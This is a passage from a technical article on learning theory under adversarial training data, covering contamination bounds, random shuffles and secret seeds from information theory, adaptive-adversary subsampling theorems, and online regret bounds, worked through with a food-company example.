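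The learner looks for a rule h whose error relative to each candidate c is no larger than c's certificate. If a candidate implies a lot of tampering, h may have a large error relative to it. The true rule's certificate is at most about η, whatever F is, because the adversary changed only ηn records. So any such h has error at most about η relative to the true rule, even though the learner never finds out which rule that is.

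To find such an h, Klivans and colleagues keep a weighted vote over the rules in the class, which starts with one arbitrary rule. They need the labelled file and a separate set of clean inputs without labels. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner forms a rule h for this round, the majority vote of about 64/ε² rules drawn at random from the weighted vote.
2. It sets the group F for each candidate c. An input can enter F only where c agrees with the weighted vote, and it enters with probability m/(1 + m), where m is the vote's margin, from 0 for a tie to 1 for unanimity.
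3. It scores each candidate by taking the error of h relative to c on the clean inputs and subtracting c's certificate. A positive score means that h is wrong too often if c is true.
4. One ERM call finds a candidate with a high total score over the earlier rounds, with a penalty for moving far from the starting vote. In round t, the learner gives this candidate a weight of 2/√t in the vote (or 1 in the first few rounds) and scales down the rest.

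After the last round, the learner makes each prediction by picking one of the rounds at random and using the h from that round.

One ERM call is enough for the last step because, once the vote is fixed, a candidate's score is a sum over records, and each term depends only on the label the candidate gives that record. The candidate with the highest score is therefore the one with the lowest weighted error on a set of records. The learner can turn this set into an ordinary training set by sampling records in proportion to their weights.

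The loop ends with a good rule because the true rule's average score stays low. Blanc had proved that, for any current vote, the scores in a round averaged over that vote are at most ε. Klivans and colleagues treat the sequence of votes as an online learning problem and bound its regret. After T rounds, the total score of any fixed candidate, including the true rule, exceeds the total for the votes by at most a constant times T^(3/4). Dividing by T shows that the true rule's average score is at most ε plus a constant times 1/T^(1/4), so the average error of h is at most η plus a small excess.

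The excess shrinks as T^(-1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. The stated number of rounds is (300/ε)^4, with one ERM call in each. At ε = 0.1 that is 8.1 × 10^13 calls, which would take two and a half years at a million calls a second. If η is 5 percent, this would guarantee an error of at most 15 percent, while a single ERM call on a large enough sample guarantees little more than 10 percent. The method's guarantee improves on ERM's only if ε is smaller than η. Guaranteeing at most 6 percent requires ε = 0.01, which takes 8.1 × 10^17 calls. The 3η/2 learner guarantees 8.5 percent with about 64,000 calls.

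These numbers are upper limits from a proof, and a real run might need far fewer rounds. After any round, the learner could make one more ERM call to find the candidate with the highest average score so far. If that score is below ε/4, the proof's conclusion already holds and the loop can stop.

The method also needs a large number of clean inputs. It takes labelled samples of order d/ε² and clean unlabelled inputs of order d/ε⁴ (leaving out a logarithm), which must come from a source the adversary can't touch. For the company, these would be readings from batches that nobody has opened. But if it trusts that many readings, it could open some of those batches and label them itself. Under ordinary learning theory, about d/ε clean labelled records are enough for an error of ε, without the supplier's file. So the method makes sense only when clean inputs are plentiful but the company can't get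 even a modest number of trustworthy labels.

### When ERM itself is too hard

These counts assume that each ERM call takes little compute, but as Klivans and colleagues note, ERM for linear rules is NP-hard in the worst case. If some linear rule fits every record, finding one is easy, because each record is a linear constraint and standard software can satisfy them all. If no linear rule fits every record, the learner has to choose which records to misclassify, and there is no known fast way to find the smallest such set. With two inputs and 1,000 records, a linear rule can split the records in about a million ways, and a computer can try them all, but with 20 inputs there are more than 10^41 ways.

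Klivans and colleagues have a second algorithm that avoids ERM by searching over polynomials instead of rules. It requires that some polynomial of low degree is close, on average over genuine inputs, to the true rule's labels, written as +1 and −1. The scores in the loop depend linearly on the polynomial's coefficients, so the learner can improve them with simple gradient steps. Polynomials can take huge values on forged inputs, so the learner also filters the file in every round. The error is again η + ε. (They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to complete this proof, and report that they verified it fully.)

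The algorithm also requires genuine inputs to come from a distribution on which polynomials rarely take values far above their average size. Gaussian distributions and independent binary inputs both have this property. Some such restriction seems unavoidable, since most theorists believe that learning linear rules is intractable under arbitrary distributions even when only the labels are corrupted.

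A polynomial of degree ℓ on k inputs has about k^ℓ coefficients, so the running time depends mainly on the degree. For a single linear rule on Gaussian inputs or fair binary ones, the time is k to the power Õ(1/ε²), where the tilde hides logarithms. At ε = 0.1, the exponent is around 100 before constants, which means on the order of 10^100 steps for ten inputs. The time is polynomial in the number of inputs for any fixed ε, as the theory requires, but running that many steps is infeasible. Learning a decision tree of size s on fair binary inputs is much faster. It takes k to the power O(log(s/ε)), and the logarithm is about 7 for s = 100 and ε = 0.1. Monotone functions, whose output never goes from 1 to 0 when an input goes from 0 to 1, take k to the power Õ(√k/ε), so the exponent grows with the number of inputs.

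Despite these running times, the result is a theoretical advance, because earlier efficient algorithms guaranteed an error of only 2η or worse, even for one linear rule on Gaussian inputs. The work also connects bad inputs to the better-understood problem of bad labels. If an algorithm that uses only averages over the sample can efficiently learn a natural class from bad labels, on Gaussian or fair binary inputs, then that class is also efficiently learnable under bounded contamination, though with a much larger exponent. For binary inputs, this result relies on a theorem that Klivans and colleagues have not verified, from OpenAI's 2026 bulk release of mathematical papers.

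### Whether choosing the victims makes learning harder

An adversary who can choose which records to destroy raises the lowest reachable error, as the product codes showed. Blanc and colleagues compared malicious noise with nasty noise (bounded contamination with a random number of replacements) to see whether this choice also makes learning computationally harder. They found that it depends on whether the learner must handle every distribution or only one.

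If the learner has to handle every distribution, the choice between malicious and nasty noise makes little difference to the computation required. Any efficient learner with error e under malicious noise can be converted into an efficient one with error of about e(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. Substituting the best malicious-noise error, η/(2(1 − η)), gives exactly 3η/2, so no conversion could do better in general.

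For a single known distribution, efficient algorithms can tolerate arbitrarily more malicious noise than nasty noise on some classes. Blanc and colleagues prove this by assuming that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. For any ratio, say 100, they construct a class that an efficient algorithm learns to high accuracy at some rate η of malicious noise, while no efficient algorithm gets even 51 percent of answers right at a rate of η/100 of nasty noise. Brute force would still succeed, so the difficulty is purely computational. They built these classes for the proof from cryptographic functions and error-correcting codes, and the result doesn't show that the classes people use in practice behave this way.

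The gap is much smaller for algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, meaning that adding the same input twice with opposite labels doesn't change their output. If such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η on a known distribution, it can be converted into one that tolerates nasty noise at almost η/2. Other algorithms can do better against malicious noise because a contradictory pair shows that the adversary wrote at least one of the two records. A developer who finds an efficient algorithm with a malicious-noise guarantee for one distribution should therefore check whether it ignores contradictions before relying on it against a supplier who can choose which records to delete.

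The last three columns of the table below leave out constants and logarithms. Here d is the VC dimension, k is the number of inputs, and the percentages are for η = 5 percent. Every error except those for targeted poisoning has an added ε.

| Setting | Best error | Samples | Running time | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded contamination, deterministic learner | 2η (10%) | d/ε² | One ERM call | None about the inputs |
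| Bounded contamination, randomised learner | 3η/2 (7.5%) | d/ε² | 1/ε ERM calls | Adversary can't foresee the coin tosses |
| Bounded contamination, randomised learner, genuine inputs known | η (5%) | d/ε² labelled, d/ε⁴ clean unlabelled | 1/ε⁴ ERM calls | As above, and a trusted source of inputs |
| The same for one linear rule, without ERM | η (5%) | k to the power 1/ε² | k to the power 1/ε² | As above, and Gaussian or fair binary inputs |
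| Label changes only, randomised learner | η (5%) | d/ε⁴ | 1/ε² ERM calls | Adversary can't alter inputs |
| Malicious noise, deterministic learner | η/(1 − η) (5.3%) | d/ε² | One ERM call | Chance picks the lost samples |
| Malicious noise, randomised learner | Half of η/(1 − η) (2.6%) | d/ε² | 1/ε ERM calls | Chance picks the lost samples |
| Targeted poisoning, realisable | Order dη | At least 1/η | No efficient general method | Some rule fits all genuine data |
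| Targeted poisoning, agnostic | Best rule's error plus order √(dη) | At least 1/η | No efficient general method | Learner randomises |

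## Using secret randomness to protect against every sample sequence

The error limits in the previous section depend on how many records an adversary replaces. For many procedures, the position of the bad records in the file also matters. If a company checks only the first 2,000 lines of each file, a supplier can put every bad record further down. The company can prevent this by first shuffling the file into an order the supplier can't predict. Information theorists have proved, mostly for communication systems, how much protection such a shuffle gives and how much secret randomness it needs. Learning theorists have since proved related results for training data.

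### A source that changes at every step

An arbitrarily varying source has a finite set S of states, and each state s has its own probability distribution P_s over the source's possible symbols. At every step an adversary picks a state, and the source draws a symbol from that state's distribution. Budkuley, Dey and Prabhakaran (2017), in *Coding for Arbitrarily Varying Remote Sources*, mention several versions that differ in what the adversary knows. In Berger's version the adversary, called the switcher, sees only past symbols, while in the paper's own version the adversary sees all of the source's data in advance.

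Suppose a sender wants to compress n symbols into as few bits as possible, and a receiver must be able to recover all of them with high probability, whatever states the adversary picks. For long sequences, the number of bits needed per symbol is

R = max over q of H(Σ_s q(s) P_s).

Here q gives each state a weight, and the sum is the mixture of distributions with those weights. H is the entropy of the mixture, which is the number of bits per symbol needed for independent draws from one known distribution.

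One coin lands heads with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.9. Each has an entropy of 0.469 bits per toss, so 1,000 tosses of a known coin fit into about 469 bits. If an adversary uses each coin half the time, half of all tosses are heads. The entropy is then 1 bit per toss, as for a fair coin, and the sender needs the full 1,000 bits. If the adversary had to use the same coin throughout, 470 bits would be enough, since one extra bit tells the receiver which coin it was. An adversary who may use the second coin for at most one toss in ten can raise the share of heads to 18 percent, which gives a rate of 0.68 bits per toss.

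The adversary can force the rate R by choosing each state at random with the weights q. The symbols are then independent draws from the mixture, and no code can compress those below their entropy. A code that fails often on average over random state sequences must also fail often on at least one particular sequence. A sender can reach R without sharing a secret with the receiver. It transmits how often each symbol occurred, which takes very few bits, and then the position of its sequence in an agreed list of all sequences with those counts. Whatever the adversary does, the counts are almost certain to be close to those of some mixture, and the list for such counts is short enough.

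Switching between states doesn't always help the adversary. In *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026) consider a tester with a small memory who must decide which of two sets of coins an adversary is using. Suppose the coins in one set land heads 10 to 40 percent of the time and those in the other 60 to 90 percent. Before each toss, the adversary sees all past tosses and everything the tester's memory has held, then picks any coin from the set in use. By their formula, a randomised tester whose memory has ten possible settings can get its long-run error arbitrarily close to 2.5 percent. The error would be the same if the adversary always used the 40 percent coin from the first set or the 60 percent coin from the second, because those two are the hardest to tell apart.

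### Why a shuffle works against every order

Suppose the food company receives a file of 10,000 records and wants to estimate the share that are bad to within 10 percentage points. Checking a record means opening a batch, so the company checks only the first 2,000. The supplier has put the file's 2,000 bad records at the end, so the company finds none and estimates the bad share at zero, when it is really 20 percent. If the company shuffles the file before checking, about 400 of the bad records land among the first 2,000, and the estimate is close to 20 percent.

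Ahlswede's robustification technique makes this argument general. Treat "good" and "bad" as the two states of a record. Suppose that a procedure fails with probability at most γ whenever each record's state is an independent random draw, whatever the probabilities of the states. If the procedure first applies a uniformly random permutation, it fails with probability at most

(n + 1)^|S| · γ

on every fixed sequence of n states, where |S| is the number of states.

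The proof groups sequences by type, which is how often each state occurs. Shuffling a sequence produces each sequence of the same type with equal probability, so the shuffled procedure's chance of failure is the average over that type. If n states are instead drawn independently, with probabilities q equal to the proportions in the original sequence, all sequences of its type are again equally likely. There are at most (n + 1)^|S| types, because each state's count lies between 0 and n. The type whose proportions match q is the most likely, so its probability is at least 1/(n + 1)^|S|. If the average chance of failure over this type were above (n + 1)^|S| · γ, the procedure would fail on independent draws with a probability above γ, which contradicts the assumption.

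Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives γ for the company's check. If each record is independently bad with probability q, the share of bad records among the first 2,000 differs from q by more than 0.1 with probability at most 2e^(−2 · 2000 · 0.1²) = 2e^(−40), or about 8.5 × 10^-18. The lemma multiplies this by 10,001², or about 10^8, because there are two states. The shuffled check therefore fails with probability at most 8.5 × 10^-10, whatever order the supplier chose.

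This example doesn't need the lemma. After a shuffle, the first 2,000 records are a random sample without replacement, and Hoeffding proved that his inequality also holds for such samples. So the failure probability is at most 8.5 × 10^-18, with no factor for the number of states. The lemma's bound is looser mostly because it uses a crude count of types. With two states and 10,000 records, the matching type always has a probability of at least about 1/125, so the true factor is no more than about 125.

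But applying the lemma requires knowing only how often the procedure fails on independent states. This helps with communication codes and training runs, which usually have no formula like the one sampling theory provides for averages. The lemma's bound does include a factor that grows exponentially with the number of states, though. If the company sorted records into four kinds, the lemma would bound the failure probability at 8.5 percent, but with five kinds the bound would exceed 1 and be useless. When the states are whole images or passages of text, the factor is vastly larger.

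A shuffle also leaves all the bad records in the file. The supplier no longer benefits from arranging them, but 20 percent of the records in the shuffled file that the learner trains on are still corrupted.

### Making do with a short secret

Communication engineers use the lemma against a jammer who picks the state of a noisy channel at each step, a model called an arbitrarily varying channel. The sender permutes the symbols before transmission and the receiver puts them back in order. *Quantum capacity under adversarial quantum noise* (Ahlswede, Bjelaković and colleagues, 2018) uses the same construction for quantum channels. It starts with a code that works when the states are independent random draws, then applies random permutations so that the code works against every state sequence.

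The sender and receiver must share a permutation that the jammer doesn't know. Specifying one permutation of 10,000 symbols takes about 118,000 bits, which is more than ten times the length of the message if each symbol is a bit. Ahlswede's elimination technique removes the need for nearly all of these secret bits. The two parties draw K permutations at random in advance, publish the list, and keep secret only which entry they will use.

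For any one state sequence, the average failure probability over the list is likely to be close to the average over all permutations. By Hoeffding's inequality, it is higher by t or more with a probability of at most e^(−2Kt²). The list has to work for all |S|^n state sequences at once, and some list does if |S|^n · e^(−2Kt²) is below 1, which means

K > n ln|S| / (2t²).

With about n² permutations, t can be of order 1/√n, so the loss vanishes as the sequences get longer. For 10,000 symbols and two states, a list of 10^8 permutations adds about 0.6 percentage points to the failure probability, and naming an entry takes 27 bits. (For the company's check, where a full shuffle almost never fails, a sharper inequality shows that some list of this size fails less than 3 times in a million on every possible order.)

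A secret is necessary because the adversary can change the state during the transmission. Bjelaković, Boche and colleagues (2012) point out in *Arbitrarily varying and compound classical-quantum channels* that shared randomness doesn't increase the achievable rate if one unknown state lasts for the whole transmission. With five possible states, some fixed code has an average error over the five no higher than a randomised code's, and its error in any one state is at most five times that average. A jammer who can switch among |S| states at each of n steps has |S|^n sequences to choose from, so the same argument would only limit the error for any one sequence to |S|^n times the average.

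### When the secret can travel over the channel

The sender and receiver might have no secret in common. In that case they can try to use the channel itself to agree on one. If any fixed code, known to the jammer, can carry messages at some positive rate, the sender first uses it to transmit the 27-bit entry number and then switches to the chosen permutation. The preamble takes up a negligible part of a long transmission, so the two parties reach the same rate as if they had shared a secret from the start. (The model assumes that the jammer can't listen in and adapt.) This is Ahlswede's dichotomy. The capacity of the channel, meaning the highest rate at which messages get through reliably, is either zero for fixed codes or exactly as high as with shared randomness. Pereg and Steinberg (2018), in *A Study on Arbitrarily Varying Channels with Causal Side Information*, give the capacity with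 shared randomness as

C = max over p of min over q of I(X; Y),

where p is the distribution of the sender's symbols, q is the jammer's mixture of states, and I(X; Y) is the information that the received symbol Y carries about the sent symbol X.

The capacity for fixed codes is zero exactly when the channel is symmetrisable, which means that the jammer can pass for a second sender. Write W(y | x, s) for the probability of receiving y when the sender transmits x in state s. The channel is symmetrisable if the jammer has a random rule J(s | x) for turning an imaginary input x into a state such that

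Σ_s W(y | x₁, s) J(s | x₂) = Σ_s W(y | x₂, s) J(s | x₁)

for all inputs x₁ and x₂ and every output y. The receiver then sees the same thing whether the sender transmits x₁ and the jammer imitates x₂, or the other way round. Ericson showed in 1985 that this makes communication with a fixed code impossible, and a few years later Csiszár and Narayan proved that nothing else does.

A simple example is a channel that adds the jammer's bit to the sender's, so that the receiver gets 0, 1 or 2. If the code is public, the jammer can encode a message of its own and transmit it. The receiver then gets the sum of two valid codewords and can't tell which one is genuine, so no fixed code works. If the sender and receiver secretly pick their code from a large collection, the jammer no longer knows which codewords are valid. Its best strategy is then to send random bits, and by the formula above the sender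 can still transmit half a bit per symbol.

The dichotomy can fail when the jammer's sequence of states is limited. Pereg and Steinberg cite Csiszár and Narayan's result that the capacity for fixed codes can then lie strictly between zero and the capacity with shared randomness. In the adding channel, for example, a jammer who can send only a few 1s can't imitate a codeword that contains many.

### Which of these results apply to learning

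Robustification applies directly to learning, because any procedure that works on a finished file can shuffle it first, and the lemma holds whatever the procedure computes afterwards. Elimination also applies, because shuffling software usually starts from a seed of 32 or 64 bits and so can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible orders of a large file. The elimination argument explains why so few orders can be enough, even if the adversary knows the whole list of them. However, it proves this only for lists drawn at random, so a developer has to trust that the software's shuffles are as good. A cryptographic generator is the safest choice, because its output is designed to be unpredictable to anyone without the seed.

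Symmetrisability resembles the argument that every learner's error is at least η, but with two indistinguishable messages in place of two indistinguishable rules. The jammer can do more damage, because it can block communication completely, while an adversary who controls 5 percent of a file can hide only a limited difference between two rules.

The dichotomy is only an analogy, because it concerns two parties who have to agree on a secret, whereas a learner can toss its own coins without telling anyone. The learner's private randomness also protects it less than a shared secret would. *Arbitrarily Varying Wiretap Channel with State Sequence Known or Unknown* (He and Luo, 2017) compares codes in which only the sender randomises with codes in which both parties share the random choice. On a symmetrisable channel, private randomness at the sender doesn't raise the capacity above zero, but shared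 randomness can, because the genuine message then has a form that the jammer can't imitate. Genuine training records have no such form, because honest suppliers don't share a secret code with the learner, so no amount of private randomness gets the learner's guaranteed error below η. The closest equivalent to shared randomness would be for honest suppliers to sign their records with cryptographic keys.

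### Training on a random subsample

Shuffling protects against an adversary who chooses the order of the records. An adaptive adversary still gains an advantage by reading the honest sample first, and some learning methods have guarantees only against oblivious adversaries.

The difference between oblivious and adaptive adversaries can be large, as Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) show with an example in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*. A procedure looks at 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and accepts if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. It accepts about 1 percent of the time, and an oblivious adversary who biases the coin slightly hardly changes this. An adaptive adversary can count the heads and change at most 50 tosses to make the procedure accept every time.

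Now suppose the tester collects a million tosses and runs the procedure on a random 10,000 of them. An adaptive adversary with the same corruption rate of 0.5 percent can alter 5,000 tosses, but only before the tester draws the subsample. It therefore can't control the exact number of heads in the subsample, so the procedure again accepts about 1 percent of the time.

The 2022 paper conjectured that subsampling works for every standard kind of corruption and proved it for adversaries who can only add samples. Blanc and Valiant (2026) proved the general case in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, which first appeared in 2024. (This is Gregory Valiant, not the Leslie Valiant who introduced the learning model.) Suppose a method uses n samples, and let d be the number of different things the adversary can turn one sample into, including leaving it alone. The developer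 collects m samples, the adaptive adversary corrupts them, and the method runs on a random n of the m. If m is of order

n⁴ (ln d)² / ε⁴,

then for any yes-or-no property of the result, such as "the error is above 6 percent", the highest probability that the adaptive adversary can achieve is within ε of the highest that an oblivious adversary with the same budget can achieve. If the adversary can replace a sample with anything, d is the size of the domain X, the set of all possible samples. If it can only delete samples or flip a binary label, d is 2 and the size of the domain doesn't matter.

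Blanc and Valiant show that, even for fair coins, this cannot be proved by finding, for each adaptive adversary, an oblivious one that produces nearly the same subsamples. An adaptive adversary who can change half of the tosses can flip whichever side came up less often, so that all the tosses agree. A subsample of two tosses is then two heads or two tails, with equal probability. No single coin produces this, because independent tosses of a coin that can land either way sometimes disagree. An oblivious adversary could produce it if it could choose at random between a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails.

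The proof extends this to every adaptive adversary by splitting its possible outputs into cases, so that within each case the subsample looks like independent draws from one corrupted distribution. The cases must be narrow enough to remove the dependence between samples but broad enough that an oblivious adversary would be allowed to make the corruption in each one. Blanc and Valiant define a case by fixing the values of k randomly chosen samples. By the pinning lemma, a result from statistical physics, this makes small groups of the remaining samples nearly independent, with an error of about n√(ln d / k). Fixing k samples creates roughly d^k cases, and the average gap between a case and an allowed corruption is then about n√(k ln d / m). Making the first error about ε requires k to be about n² ln d / ε². With this k, making the second about ε requires m to be about n⁴(ln d)²/ε⁴, the bound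 in the theorem.

This turns the adaptive adversary into a random choice among oblivious adversaries. For any property the adversary wants, one of them does at least as well as the average, so the adaptive adversary's advantage is at most ε.

In practice the guarantee requires a very large number of records. Suppose the company's sensor gives 1,000 possible readings and each record has one of two labels, so that d is 2,000 and ln d is 7.6. With ε = 0.1, and taking the theorem's unstated constant to be 1, a company with a trillion records could train on only 36 of them, chosen at random. Fewer records may suffice, but Blanc and Valiant prove that some increase in sample size is unavoidable. One of their examples is estimating how many different values a uniform distribution can take when an adversary deletes samples. Against an adaptive adversary, this takes roughly the square of the number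 of samples needed against an oblivious one. The best power of n in a general theorem therefore lies between 2 and 4. Subsampling also needs m to grow at least in proportion to ln d, up to logarithms of n.

Many developers don't need the theorem. ERM's 2η bound already holds against an adversary who reads the whole sample. Blanc, Lange and colleagues also proved that adaptivity gives the adversary almost no advantage against statistical query algorithms, which use the sample only to estimate averages. Every algorithm they knew of with a proven guarantee against adversarial noise could be written in this form. Subsampling is mainly useful for methods that depend on fine details of the sample, as the multiple-of-100 procedure does, or methods whose guarantee covers only an oblivious adversary.

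Blanc and Valiant's theorem shows that once the learner subsamples, an adversary who has read the data can do little more than one who hasn't. They conclude that keeping a dataset private adds little protection, and that it matters more to keep secret which samples the learner will use.

A random subsample, like a shuffle, has about the same corruption rate as the full set, but it contains fewer poisoned samples. If an outsider has placed 300 pages among 10 million and the developer trains on a random million, about 30 of those pages remain. That could matter for attacks that need a minimum number of poisoned samples, but the developer also loses nine tenths of the honest data. The developer can also use a split for partitioned training, in which several models each learn from a different part of the data and then vote.

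### A class that subsampling can't protect

*On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) proves a result that seems to contradict this equivalence. It studies learners that estimate an entire distribution rather than a labelling rule. Earlier work had shown that if a class of distributions is learnable from clean samples, it is also learnable when an oblivious adversary adds samples. Lechner and colleagues prove that this does not hold for adaptive adversaries by describing a class that is learnable from clean samples but on which every learner fails when an adaptive adversary adds samples, no matter how many samples the learner collects.

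Each distribution in the class has a finite list of numbers. Most samples are blank, some contain a random number from the list, and a very few contain a code that identifies the list. With clean samples, the learner waits until it sees a code and then knows the whole distribution. Without the code, it could not learn the distribution, because the list can be so long that no number appears twice, and a few numbers from a huge list look the same as a few from a much shorter list inside it.

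An adaptive adversary reads the numbers drawn from the huge list, finds a much shorter list that contains all of them, and adds the code for that list. If the short list is the true one, the adversary adds the code for a huge list that includes it. Either way, the learner sees two codes that fit every number and can't tell which is genuine. An oblivious adversary has to choose its false code before the draw. A short list chosen in advance will almost certainly miss some of the numbers drawn, which exposes the false code.

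The two theorems are consistent because they make different assumptions about the domain. Blanc and Valiant's sample size grows with ln d. In the lottery, there is no limit on the numbers or codes that the adversary can add, so d is infinite and no finite sample is large enough. If tickets could have at most 20 digits, subsampling would work again, with a sample size that grows with the number of digits. Lechner and colleagues give this explanation and call their learning problem somewhat contrived. Real data have finite precision, and Blanc and Valiant argue that ln d is usually no larger than a polynomial in the number of samples, because a program can read only a limited number of bits of each one. The lottery does show that any such theorem covering all learning problems must depend on the domain size.

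### Quantum states from an untrusted device

Physicists have a similar problem when they test a device that is supposed to prepare the same quantum state repeatedly. Most methods for learning about the state assume that the copies are identical and independent, but a faulty device may drift, and a dishonest manufacturer could vary the copies on purpose. Fawzi, Kueng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Properties of Quantum States Without the IID Assumption*, drop this assumption by putting the N copies in random order. The learner measures some of them and makes a prediction, which counts as correct if it fits a copy the learner held back.

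As in the pinning argument, measuring a random subset of the copies makes the rest behave almost independently. If the original method needs k copies of a state with dimension d (2 to the power of the number of quantum bits), the general conversion needs on the order of k³d² log d copies. If the method measures each copy separately and chooses its measurements in advance, k² log d copies are enough, apart from logarithms of N. For ten quantum bits and k = 100, ignoring constants and the desired accuracy, the general conversion needs about 7 × 10^12 copies, while the conversion for such methods needs about 2 × 10^7.

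Fawzi and colleagues also show why their definition of success averages over orders that the learner never sees. If the prediction were judged separately for each order, no learner could get its failure probability below one quarter on every input, even when estimating the average of a string of bits. Once the order is fixed, the held-back bit is a definite 0 or 1, so a learner that correctly reports an average of one half would be wrong either way.

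### How the protection can fail

All of these guarantees assume that the adversary acts without knowing the random choices. A supplier who knows the company's shuffling seed can work out which 2,000 lines the company will check and keep the bad records off them. The estimate is then always zero, as it would be without shuffling. He and Luo mention the same danger in communication, where an eavesdropper who learns the shared random choice can pick the channel's states accordingly.

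Reusing a seed has the same effect as leaking it. Suppose the company checks a new file of 10,000 records every month and sends the supplier a report that lists the lines it opened. If the seed stays the same, the supplier can learn from the first report which lines the company will open in every later month. The guarantee for a single file does not cover these later files, because it assumes a fresh random choice that is independent of the file.

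If the company draws the seed after the supplier has lost all access to the file, it can publish the seed immediately, since the supplier can no longer change the file in response. It could also take the seed from a public lottery held after the deadline, so that outsiders can verify the shuffle. Randomised learners under targeted poisoning can also use a public seed if they draw it late enough. But a jammer acts during the transmission, so the sender and receiver have to keep their secret until it ends.

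The shuffle gives no protection against an adversary who can still edit the data afterward. This could be an employee with access to the shuffled file, or an outsider who controls the content at web links that the developer downloads only after choosing the subsample. The shuffle helps only if the developer stores the content itself, or at least its fingerprints, before drawing the seed.

Shuffling also requires having all of the data at the start. Pereg and Steinberg had to modify Ahlswede's original technique because their sender learns the channel's state one step at a time, and the original would have the sender use states that haven't occurred yet. Similarly, a learner that must label each record as it arrives can't move later records forward, so it needs a guarantee that holds for any order the adversary chooses.

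## Learning from a stream in which every sample may be hostile

Suppose the company must label each batch on arrival. The software receives a reading, labels the batch, receives a report of the answer, and updates its rule before the next reading. The supplier chooses every reading and writes every report, so η may be 1 and the bounds in terms of η are useless.

What the learner can still limit is its regret after T rounds:

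Regret = the learner's mistakes − min over h of the mistakes that rule h makes on the same T records

Low regret on this sequence doesn't mean the learner will do well on clean data later. If real batches spoil at 50 but the supplier writes every report as though they spoiled at 80, the best fixed rule on the sequence is a cut-off at 80. A learner with low regret will settle near 80 and then mislabel about 30 percent of real batches. Low regret implies good performance on clean data only when the records are honest, independent draws. In that case, if a company picks one round at random and keeps the rule from that round, its expected error is at most regret/T above that of the best rule.

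### Halving and weighted majority

Suppose the sensor is digital and gives one of 1,024 readings. There are 1,025 different cut-offs, including one above every reading, which labels every reading "fine".

If some cut-off fits all the reports, the company can use the halving algorithm. It keeps a list of the cut-offs that fit every report so far and predicts the label that most of them give. Whenever the prediction is wrong, at least half the cut-offs on the list gave the wrong label, and the algorithm deletes them. After m mistakes, at most 1,025/2^m cut-offs remain. The true one is always among them, so 2^m can't exceed 1,025, and the algorithm makes at most 10 mistakes however long the stream runs. But a single false report can make the algorithm delete the true cut-off, and contradictory reports will empty the list.

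Weighted majority copes with false reports by reducing a rule's influence instead of deleting the rule. Each of the N rules starts with a weight of 1. The learner predicts "spoiled" with a probability equal to the fraction of the total weight on rules that predict "spoiled". After the report, it multiplies the weight of every rule that disagreed with it by e^(−λ), where λ is a small positive number.

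The proof follows the total weight. In any round, let p be the share of the weight on rules that get the label wrong, which is also the learner's chance of a mistake. The update multiplies the total weight by 1 − p + pe^(−λ). By another of Hoeffding's inequalities, this is at most e^(−λp + λ²/8). If M is the sum of these chances over all T rounds, the total weight ends at no more than N·e^(−λM + λ²T/8). The best rule, with L mistakes, still has weight e^(−λL), and the total can't be smaller than that. Taking logarithms gives

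M − L ≤ (ln N)/λ + λT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √((T ln N)/2). For 1,025 rules and 10,000 rounds, λ is about 0.074, so a rule loses about 7 percent of its weight for each mistake. Each of the two terms is then about 93, and the expected regret is at most about 186. Over a million rounds it is at most about 1,862, so the bound on regret per round falls from 1.9 percent to 0.19 percent.

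This bound holds even if the supplier knows the algorithm and has seen every earlier prediction, as long as it can't foresee the next coin toss. Against a deterministic learner, the supplier can work out each prediction and report the opposite, making the learner wrong in all 10,000 rounds. At least one of the rules "always spoiled" and "always fine" is right at least half the time, so the regret is at least 5,000.

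### Why cut-offs on the real line can fail forever

Halving's limit of 10 mistakes came from the number of possible readings. A sensor with only three readings, 1, 2 and 3, has four possible cut-offs. The supplier first sends a 2. If it labels the 2 "fine", it sends a 3 next, and if it labels the 2 "spoiled", it sends a 1. This plan is a mistake tree, in which each node is a reading and each branch is a label. Each of the four paths through the tree fits some cut-off, so the supplier can declare the learner wrong both times without contradicting itself.

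The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of the deepest such tree in which every path fits some rule in the class. It is 2 for three readings and 10 for 1,024. Littlestone showed that when some rule fits every label, this dimension is, up to a constant factor, the fewest mistakes a learner can guarantee, a result recounted by Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) showed in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* that if labels can be false, the best possible regret is of order √(dT), where d is now the Littlestone dimension.

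On the real line, the tree has infinite depth. The supplier sends the midpoint of the range where the cut-off could still lie, declares the learner wrong, and repeats this on the half that remains. A deterministic learner is wrong every time, and if the supplier picks its labels by coin toss, a randomised one is wrong half the time. Yet the VC dimension of cut-offs is still 1, and a learner can make few mistakes when the readings are independent. For example, a learner can label a reading "spoiled" if it is higher than every reading reported fine so far. It errs only when a new reading is the highest fine one yet, which happens in round n with a probability of at most 1/n. Over 10,000 rounds, that adds up to fewer than 10 expected mistakes.

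Real sensors have finite precision, so an adversary cannot force mistakes forever when the input is a single reading. With 64-bit readings, halving makes at most 64 mistakes. The infinite dimension matters more as a sign that the mistake bound depends on the precision of the data, and such bounds get worse as the inputs become more numerous and more detailed.

### Limiting how precisely the adversary can aim

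The midpoint attack has to place readings ever more precisely. A smoothed adversary can't do this, because it chooses a distribution for each reading and that distribution can't be too concentrated. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) describes this condition as a limit on a ratio of densities. If no part of the company's 0-to-100 scale may receive more than 100 times the probability that an even spread would give it, the supplier has to spread each reading over at least one unit. The supplier can still choose any label.

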